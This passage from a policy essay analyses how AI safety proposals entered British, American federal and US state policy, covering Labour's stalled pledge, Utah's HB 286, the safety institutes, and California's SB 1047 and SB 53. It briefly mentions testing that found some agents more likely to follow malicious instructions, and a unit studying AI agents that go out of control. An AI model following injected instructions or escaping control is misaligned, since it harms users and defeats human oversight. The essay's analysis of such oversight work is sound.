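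The manifesto sentence that promised rules for AI developers also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. The government kept the deepfake promise by adding an offence to its data bill. Ministers could point to obvious victims, and a fairly simple change to the criminal law was enough. Rules for developers needed many more decisions, about which models to cover, what tests to require and who would enforce them. As late as October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

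Lack of parliamentary time can explain only part of the delay. Peers proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government rejected them, telling the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" (Mondaq, 2026). So ministers could have used this bill to pass some AI rules, much as Congress uses the annual defence bill.

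In Kingdon's terms, Labour had its political opportunity in 2024, before it had a proposal ready and before most politicians saw the problem as urgent. By autumn 2026 the problem looked urgent, but ministers had still not agreed on a proposal, and they had settled the session's programme before Burnham took office.

A rival explanation is that Britain did not want to offend the American government or the companies whose models it wanted to test. This would explain both the delay in 2025 and Burnham's preference for an international agreement. Cabinet papers could help decide between the two. A finished draft that ministers held back after American objections would support this one, while several unfinished drafts with different aims would support the first.

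Labour may still keep its promise. According to Mondaq's commentary, another King's Speech is not expected before late 2027, but the next general election need not take place until 2029. Even without a law, the pledge has had some influence, because Sobel and others could quote it against their own leaders.

### A Republican bill and a Republican White House

Sobel needed his party leaders' help because they controlled Parliament's timetable. In Utah, leaders who held no office in the state helped stop a member of their own party.

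Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, proposed HB 286 in 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and was likely to be used by minors. The bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

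A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and viewed it as "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate.

A president has no formal part in making Utah law, so he is not one of the state's veto players. This president had influence because the legislators belonged to his party and might one day want his endorsement or his administration's help. The letter may not have been decisive, since Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year and many bills run out of time. But a Republican majority would probably have given less weight to the same letter from a Democratic White House.

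In June, Fiefia won a Republican primary for the state Senate, beating Dan McCay, a sitting senator, by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have preferred him for reasons unrelated to AI, so the result is weak evidence that they wanted his bill. But it shows that a Republican could oppose the White House on AI and still win a party primary, at least in one Utah district.

Republicans in Congress were divided too. In September 2026 Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress was "less qualified" than the people developing the technology to write rules for it, as Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports. Later that week three Republicans, including Obernolte, joined seven Democrats in asking House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.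 House members can force a floor vote if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but a Republican who signed one would have been openly defying the Speaker. Their letter instead asked him to act.

### What the midterms can show

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy".

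The poll is weak evidence for a mandate on AI safety because it asked about AI and data centres together. A voter who worries about electricity bills could give the same answer as one who worries about extinction. Local votes suggest that this difference matters. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 measures on data centres were on ballots around the country, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. The campaigns were mainly about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

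An issue can also matter to most voters without helping either party. Suppose 550 of 1,000 voters say AI weighed heavily on their choice, and 297 of them (54%) vote Democratic. If 243 of the other 450 (also 54%) vote Democratic, there is no evidence that AI moved votes toward either party. Even if the two groups voted differently, the cause would be uncertain, because people often adopt the concerns of a party they already support.

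A survey of the same people before the campaign and after the vote could show whether those worried about AI changed sides, which an exit poll can't show because it interviews each voter only once. Researchers could also ask people to choose between hypothetical candidates whose AI policies vary at random. This would show how much those policies matter compared with party, which an exit poll also can't show.

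Politicians may act on the poll whether or not the issue of AI decided any seats. New committee chairs can cite it as a sign of the national mood.

Sixteen days after the election, Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is a voluntary group of members and has no power to send bills to the floor. This one plans to draft and endorse bills, arrange briefings after serious AI incidents and involve members who do not sit on the relevant committees, according to Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026).

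The caucus started with 29 members, including its three chairs. Eight of the 29 were Republicans, three of them from Utah, which has only four House seats. Members do not have to support any particular policy. They include Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Obernolte, who wanted to preempt state laws. The membership list is better evidence of interest within both parties than of support for any bill.

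### Whether one party should own the issue

Political scientists say that a party owns an issue when voters trust it more than its rivals to handle it. John Petrocik developed the idea in a 1996 study of American presidential elections. Ownership might bring a safety idea into policy sooner, because the party has a reason to act and its supporters will complain if it does not. It might also make the policy end sooner, since the other party has little reason to keep a rival's achievement.

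By late 2026 some Democrats were trying to make AI safety their party's issue. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence in September, while possible presidential candidates for 2028 hurried to publish their own plans, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also pause the development of advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. After the midterms Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wanted the pause and the ban at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1", according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Hawley's proposals and the Republicans in the caucus suggest that Democrats do not yet own the issue, and it is hard to say how close they are without polls on which party voters trust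 more to handle AI risks.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, which fits the supposed trade-off fairly well. So does Thrower's finding that orders are more at risk after the White House changes party. But Sunak's testing institute survived a change of government, perhaps because Labour had no reason to see it as a Conservative cause.

A party that claims an idea as its own can protect it for as long as it keeps winning elections. Sweden's Social Democrats adopted public works at union wages as their own policy in the 1930s, and it lasted because they remained in office for most of the next four decades.

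Party ownership of an idea does not always speed its entry into policy either. Labour put its AI pledge in a manifesto and won easily, but passed no law to fulfil it. The pledge study also found that in coalition governments, a party was more likely to fulfil a pledge if another governing party had made a similar one.

Party ownership probably helps an idea enter policy most when the party can act alone, as a president can with an executive order. An American statute usually needs votes from both parties in the Senate, so ownership could delay an idea's entry by making it politically risky for the other party to cooperate. The effect of ownership is also hard to separate from that of controversy. If parties mostly claim ideas that their opponents already dislike, the resulting policies would be at risk after an election even if neither party owned them.

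The next Congress will provide some evidence. If Democrats campaign on AI safety and fewer Republicans then sponsor frontier-model bills, the reason may be Democrats' ownership of the issue, but it may also be that the bills are stricter. A fairer test would be whether Republicans who supported the FRONTIER Act in 2026 still support the same provisions once Democrats control the House.

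## Expert bodies: how specialists get ideas into government

Labour's promised law stalled partly because ministers could not decide which models it should cover or what tests it should require. Politicians rarely know enough to answer such questions themselves, so they ask specialists. Their choice of specialists may affect which safety ideas get into a draft, and how early.

### Epistemic communities

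The political scientist Peter Haas studied how groups of specialists come to influence governments. In a 1992 article, *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, he called such a group an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise in a field and share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. Most whole professions are too divided to meet this definition.

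Haas thinks groups of specialists gain influence when officials are uncertain. A shock or a new technology leaves ministers unsure what is happening or what their options would achieve, so they look for advice. Specialists who already have an explanation can then define the problem and suggest remedies. Governments give some of them posts, where they write drafts and choose which options ministers see. Their influence is most likely to last if they keep those posts.

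Haas's best-known evidence comes from the Mediterranean, where coastal states began a joint effort against pollution under a UN plan in 1975. Algeria at first suspected that pollution controls would hold back its industry. Haas found that governments became more supportive of the effort after marine scientists and ecologists gained positions in them, and that Algeria and Egypt both changed their policies. The order of events supports his argument, but a government already coming to favor pollution controls would also have been more likely to appoint ecologists.

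Haas's account implies that a safety idea should enter policy soon after an event that confuses officials, and soonest where its supporters already hold official posts or get them quickly. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 were plausibly such events. It is less clear that AI researchers form an epistemic community. Those who signed the 2023 statement on extinction shared a belief about the danger, but other leading researchers, such as Yann LeCun, then at Meta, disagreed. Officials had to choose between groups of experts, and uncertainty alone can't explain which group they chose.

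### Knowledge regimes

In *The National Origins of Policy Ideas* (2014), Campbell and the Danish political scientist Ove Pedersen compare how the United States, France, Germany and Denmark have produced policy advice since the 1970s. They call the organisations that produce it, and the rules those organisations work under, a "knowledge regime". After economic crisis in the 1970s discredited much existing advice, all four countries reorganised their sources of advice but did not converge on one model.

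In the United States, privately funded think tanks compete for donors and politicians' attention, and many have become more partisan. The French state produces much of its own advice. Germany pays for economic research institutes and foundations attached to its parties. Denmark relied on commissions where unions, employers and officials bargained, and it gradually gave more weight to technical analysis.

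Campbell and Pedersen studied how countries organise advice rather than when they adopt policies, but their findings have implications for timing. When a shock hits the United States, think tanks will probably have proposals ready, and politicians can pick the ones they like. An idea may enter policy quickly and be dropped when the other party brings in its own experts. Where experts must first agree with one another and with organised interests, ideas should take longer to enter policy and be reversed less often. If the same specialists take office in two countries, Haas's work suggests the results will be similar, while Campbell and Pedersen's suggests they will differ.

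### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had technical experts of its own. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, partly because it had been relying on scientists who worked for the executive branch. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Committees asked it for studies, which set out policy options without recommending one. The office produced about 750 reports.

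The office was caught up in politics despite its balance between the parties. In 1984, a year after Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter. Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too unlikely to be a basis for national policy. Supporters of the shield resented the paper for years.

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own costs. They stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995. Its past conclusions may have counted against it, but the same leaders also cut committee staff by about a third, so they evidently did want to save money. Some Republicans, including Amo Houghton of New York, had tried to keep the office open.

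Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still exists in law. A statute stays in force until the House, the Senate and the president agree to repeal it, but its funding ends each year unless they agree to renew it.

The idea survived after the office closed. Britain's Parliament has had a similar office since 1989. Charities and other donors paid for it at first, and Parliament took over the cost a few years later.

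### Two testing institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute within the executive in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) credits the model to the taskforce Britain set up in April 2023 and counts Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, as part of the same wave. All three institutes were technical bodies concerned with advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers.

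The British institute is a research organisation inside a ministry and has no statute of its own. Its mission, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. It would test AI systems for misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control, but the ministry said it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies would share information with it voluntarily.

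The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It had about a dozen staff in 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, when the British one already had dozens of researchers. Their budgets have since moved further apart:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Science ministry | National Institute of Standards and Technology |
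| Name since 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, renamed again in autumn 2026 |
| Annual budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
| Leadership, November 2026 | Two directors | Acting director |

The British figure comes from Mint, which also reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025. In October 2026 the chancellor added £120 million, plus £40 million for a separate unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

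The United States has most of the leading AI developers, yet it spends far less than Britain on its civilian testing body. If governments built expertise because they had AI companies, one would expect the United States to spend more. But it also has large intelligence agencies that can test models, and the June 2026 executive order gave them much of that work. Britain may be spending more because it has fewer other ways to learn about American models.

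### Surviving a change of government

Labour took office in July 2024 and Trump in January 2025, and both kept the institutes. Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a product, so developers had little reason to want either one closed. Developers also gained from cooperating, because only governments can test a model against classified knowledge about weapons. OpenAI later lobbied for the American centre. Both institutes were cheap, and a new minister could change their aims without passing a law.

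Ministers used that freedom in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the British institute. Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’* recounts that it would no longer work on bias or free speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks. Critics saw the change as an attempt to please Trump. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It kept its research on loss of control, and in July it announced a £15 million fund for work on aligning AI with human intentions.

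In the United States, Trump revoked the order that had given the institute many of its tasks, but the institute stayed open because the Commerce Department had created it under existing authority. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it and told it to examine demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American firms. That autumn it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The institute reported that agents built on one of these models were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. This safety finding also helped the administration argue for American products.

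The institutes outlasted some of the ideas behind them. Testing for dangerous capabilities continued in both countries, but Britain dropped the work on bias that the founding paper had included.

### Silence at the American centre

The American centre's position weakened just as models became more capable. In April 2026 the White House asked the centre's director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days after he started. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In July, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next director, Chris Fall, had left after three months and that the head of the parent institute had taken over temporarily.

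In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out Trump's new order on testing. The centre kept testing models internally. The White House had already made it take down an announcement of work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, Hindustan Times reports.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that by October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The administration also gave the centre its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports critics' worries that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence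 and money. Both could happen, since a minister may listen more to an adviser who gives up the right to speak in public.

Some members of Congress want to establish the centre in law. In June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would do so and authorise $20 million a year through 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it until members could agree on a figure.

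The history of the old technology office suggests that such a law would make the centre harder to abolish but would not guarantee its funding. Authorising money only permits Congress to provide it, so Congress would still decide each year how much the centre received. To protect the centre's findings as well, Congress would have to require the centre to publish them.

### When Britain lost access to American models

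The British institute could publish its findings, but it depended on companies to give it models to test. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute examine it first, although American bodies had examined it. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, told the chair of a Commons committee that nobody outside the United States had received access. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

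Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Burnham was in New York at the time, proposing that the institute take a leading role in international AI safety.

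The Americans reversed their decision within weeks. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would again see leading models before release, and credited a recent meeting between King Charles, ministers and technology executives. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that, when asked how long this would last, he said a country that relied on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the institute had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

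A body without statutory powers cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, delay its release or repair it. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then choose not to sell there, and the American government could still forbid it to share the model. The institute's access in 2026 depended on diplomacy, which a British statute could not have entirely replaced.

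Persuasion sometimes works. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's computer or online accounts, and that OpenAI's engineers had fixed them within one business day. The company wanted its product to be secure, so this shows little about how it would respond if a finding threatened a profitable release.

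### Fellowships, philanthropy and appointments

In 2023 critics began to argue that people worried about catastrophic risk had gained too much influence in both capitals. That October, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon later reported that staff at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had helped draft Biden's executive order in a year when RAND received more than $15 million from the same foundation.

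Britain and the United States both appointed AI safety specialists from outside government. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, advised Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Jade Leung worked on AI governance at Oxford and OpenAI before joining what is now Britain's AI Security Institute. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

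Critics object that a small group with shared friends, donors and assumptions advised both governments, while researchers who studied discrimination, surveillance or labor had less access. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee complained to the standards institute about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They doubted the quality of some of the field's work and wanted an open competition for the money.

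The other complaint is closeness to companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Rules that only large developers could afford to follow might also protect those developers from competitors. Araujo and colleagues say the institutes' relations with industry are productive but could threaten the institutes' impartiality.

Defenders reply that few people knew how to test such models in 2023, and most of those who did had worked for developers or for small non-profits that studied the models. Horizon says it does not direct its fellows' work. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presents government employment as a way for researchers to avoid the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Private money is also normal in the American system that Campbell and Pedersen describe. Google, Microsoft and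 other companies paid for a separate group of AI fellows in Congress, which had not replaced its former technology office.

Specialists' access to government is well documented, but their influence is harder to establish. The best evidence is from London. In April 2023 Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times urging governments to slow the race towards "God-like AI". Two months later he became chair of the taskforce, which then put safety testing ahead of its other aims. His belief came before his appointment and probably helped him get the job, so Parsons would treat this as an idea that brought its holder power. But Sunak had already met the heads of the leading companies and announced a safety summit, so another chair might also have put safety testing first.

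These specialists have had mixed results in Washington. Biden's executive order included the reporting requirements they favoured, but it also covered civil rights, workers and privacy. The network may have helped an idea reach a president who was ready to act, but it had no comparable success in Congress, where the fellowships attracted the most attention.

Attacks by AI agents on real organisations in 2026 make the specialists' fears look less speculative. But the attacks do not show whether the specialists were selected fairly, because a narrow group can be right about one danger and still overlook others.

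### Independent panels

One way to reduce dependence on a single group is to involve more countries and keep the experts out of policymaking. At Bletchley, governments agreed to a scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, to lead it. Participating countries would nominate an advisory panel, and the British institute would provide the secretariat. The writers would summarise existing research without recommending policies, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

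The International AI Safety Report appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025, with about 100 contributors. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report's writers control the text, whereas governments must approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports line by line. The writers avoid recommendations, so they can keep the cooperation of governments that disagree about regulation. But no government has to respond to the findings.

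There is little evidence that the report has changed a particular decision. The first full edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit, where governments emphasised economic opportunity. Bengio may have had more effect through another post, which Haas would recognise as influence through office. He chaired the group that drafted the technical measures against severe risks in the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code and the report cover similar dangers, including loss of control and help with weapons.

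The European Union's AI Act also gives experts a formal role in enforcement. It creates a scientific panel of independent specialists, who must not have ties to model developers. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model and require changes, but it can also decide not to act. After an alert, it can classify a model as a systemic risk even if the model is below the Act's compute threshold.

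Unlike the British institute, the panel advises a body with legal power over developers, the European Commission. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models only since August 2026, so the panel has had little time to affect a decision.

### The letter to Burnham

The strongest recent case for expert influence on a government comes from Britain, where the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 and his office published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but added that they "remain highly uncertain". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham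 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

The institute had measurements to support part of this. It had earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Burnham read the directors' main conclusion to a committee of MPs when he announced his cabinet committee on AI. According to 10 Downing Street, he also asked the institute to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, so its staff would help write the proposals as well as define the problem.

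The letter was one of several factors. The week before, a cyberattack, probably AI-assisted, had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, and the October budget had already increased the institute's funding. The journalist Tom Ough, cited in The Week, thinks it took both the attack and the letter to persuade Burnham. Drafts of the cabinet committee's plans from before 29 November would help to separate their effects.

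Even if the letter was decisive, it led to a committee and a diplomatic proposal, not to a bill.

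## States in a federation: a second route for blocked proposals

The specialists who made little progress in Congress could also try state legislatures. An American state can pass its own AI law unless the Constitution or a federal statute prevents it. By the end of July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier models, while Congress had enacted none.

Opponents of nuclear power had made a similar move in the 1970s. A proposal that succeeds in one state may also spread to others.

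### How a policy spreads

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy choice influences another's. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) describes four ways this happens. In learning, officials look at a policy's practical and political effects elsewhere and adopt it if it succeeded. In competition, they consider whether adopting the policy would lose them business to neighbours that lack it, or whether they would gain from having the same rule as everyone else. In imitation, they copy a government they want to resemble, whatever the policy achieved there. In coercion, a higher level of government can attach conditions to grants, set its own rule or forbid lower levels to make theirs.

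Shipan and Volden tested all four on the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. For three kinds of antismoking rule, they estimated how likely each city without the rule was to adopt it in a given year. They could not observe officials' motives, so they chose a measurable circumstance to stand for each mechanism:

| Mechanism | Circumstance | Odds that a city adopts the rule |
|---|---|---|
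| Learning | Similar local rules cover ten percentage points more of the state's population | 49% higher |
| Competition | Three nearby cities of equal size lack the rule | 14% lower |
| Imitation | The nearest bigger city has the rule | About three times as high |
| Coercion | The state has a similar law | 26% lower |
| Coercion | State law preempts local rules | 94% lower |

These estimates come from testing each mechanism separately. When Shipan and Volden tested them together, the imitation effect fell to about 58% higher odds, because cities had often learned from the same big neighbour they seemed to copy. The imitation effect also faded within two years, while the effects of learning and competition lasted longer.

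Preemption had by far the largest effect. It cut the odds that a city would adopt a rule by 94%, which would lower a 20% chance of adoption to about 1.5%. The tobacco industry lobbied for preemptive state laws to stop cities from passing stricter ones. Cities were also somewhat more likely to restrict smoking where the tobacco lobby was strong in the state capital. Shipan and Volden cautiously suggest that advocates who expected to lose in the capital went to the cities instead.

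Three state laws on frontier models are far too few for this kind of statistics, but their drafts, dates and votes give some indication of which mechanisms operated.

### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It would have covered any company doing business in California, so a developer could not have avoided it by moving its headquarters to Texas. The California Legislature's final text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train.

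Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely and a written safety plan, published with any trade secrets removed. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm of similar gravity. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer intended to train a covered model. The bill also included whistleblower protections, plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and a Board of Frontier Models to approve new regulations.

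Some of these terms changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an analysis for legislators, proposed yearly outside audits from 2028, and the final bill moved the start date up to 2026. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day.

Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" and hold back useful innovation. According to Legal Dive, Wiener replied that developers now faced no binding American restrictions, "particularly given Congress's continuing paralysis".

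California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate passed SB 1047 with more than 27 votes, but the Assembly vote was six short of 54. The legislature had not overridden any governor's veto in over forty years.

### From the veto to SB 53

Supporters of regulation could also use parts of Newsom's message. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. But he wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he asked three experts to help: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticised SB 1047.

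The working group of Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June. They took no position on any bill, but they rejected the view that only harm that has already happened counts as evidence. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it could do great damage. Tobacco companies had suppressed research on smoking, and oil companies had withheld their own findings on climate change, which suggested to the group that AI developers should disclose more and accept outside checks.

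The group also reviewed what had changed since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and several developers had reported that their models were approaching the companies' own danger thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents.

Wiener had already introduced a modest successor, SB 53, in January 2025. At first it contained only SB 1047's whistleblower protections and public computing cluster. On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described the amended bill as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations.

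The dates suggest that the report mattered, although SB 1047 had already contained most of these measures. The working group seems mainly to have helped Wiener decide which parts of his old bill he could bring back. The final law left out yearly outside audits, which the group favoured. The committee had proposed starting them in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop.

Newsom signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. New York's RAISE Act followed in December:

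| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
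| Maximum fine | A share of the cost of training | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Newsom had objected most explicitly to a threshold based on size, yet SB 53 kept one. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom would evidently accept such a threshold once the duties were lighter. Legislators' support had barely changed, with a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. The veto therefore delayed a binding law by a year and kept the restrictions on releasing models out of it.

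The working group was only one possible reason Newsom changed his position. In his veto message, he had cited guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. By the time he signed SB 53, the Trump administration was treating AI rules mainly as an obstacle, so California had less reason to wait for the federal government. Industry opposition had also weakened. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill in July, but Anthropic endorsed it in September.

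Other states have set up similar bodies. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states with AI committees, 18 of which have published reports, and cites research finding that such states were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have persuaded legislators, or legislators who already wanted a law may have set up the committees.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislators started from SB 1047, the California bill Newsom had vetoed. The RAISE Act, which Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, included that bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The legislature passed the act in June, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The idea of restricting releases therefore lasted for more than a year after its defeat in California.

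Where Newsom had used a veto, Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes to the RAISE Act, so its sponsors did not have to start over. New York governors often sign a bill after legislative leaders agree to amend it in the next session. Hochul signed the act on 19 December on condition that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. It now has "nearly identical text" to SB 53, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the fines, but they kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

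New York clearly copied California's wording, but its motive is uncertain. Hochul could not have learned from SB 53's results, because she signed the RAISE Act thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. At most she had learned about its politics, since Newsom had shown that the governor of a state with a large technology industry could sign such a law. Competition, in the sense of gaining from a common rule, explains the copying better. Developers wanted to avoid two different sets of duties, and Hochul presented her law as part of a shared benchmark for the leading technology states. Imitation may also have played a part. Karch (2024), in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, explains that officials may copy a state because they think it resembles their own, whether or not its policy has worked. Letters between Hochul's office, legislators and developers from late 2025 would help separate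 these motives.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires the outside audits that California and New York had left out. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that legislators in both Illinois and New York were already considering yearly third-party audits, so Illinois can't have been simply imitating California, at least on this point. It could have learned from SB 53's first six months in force, but persistent local sponsors are a likelier explanation because the audit proposal was older than SB 53.

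In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set up a framework for independent AI audits. One of them, AB 1405, was already before California's legislature in 2025, so it did not begin as a response to Illinois. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that earlier version, *AB 1405*, describes requiring auditors to enrol with the state before they carry out any audit that state law requires. Such rules would make it easier for California to require audits of frontier developers later.

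These cases are little evidence that states will compete by weakening their rules. A smoker could drive to a restaurant in the next town, but a developer would have to give up the whole California market to escape California's law. But Newsom did worry about the state's AI industry, which by his count included 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That may be one reason he wanted a lighter law than the legislature did.

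### From Sacramento to Washington

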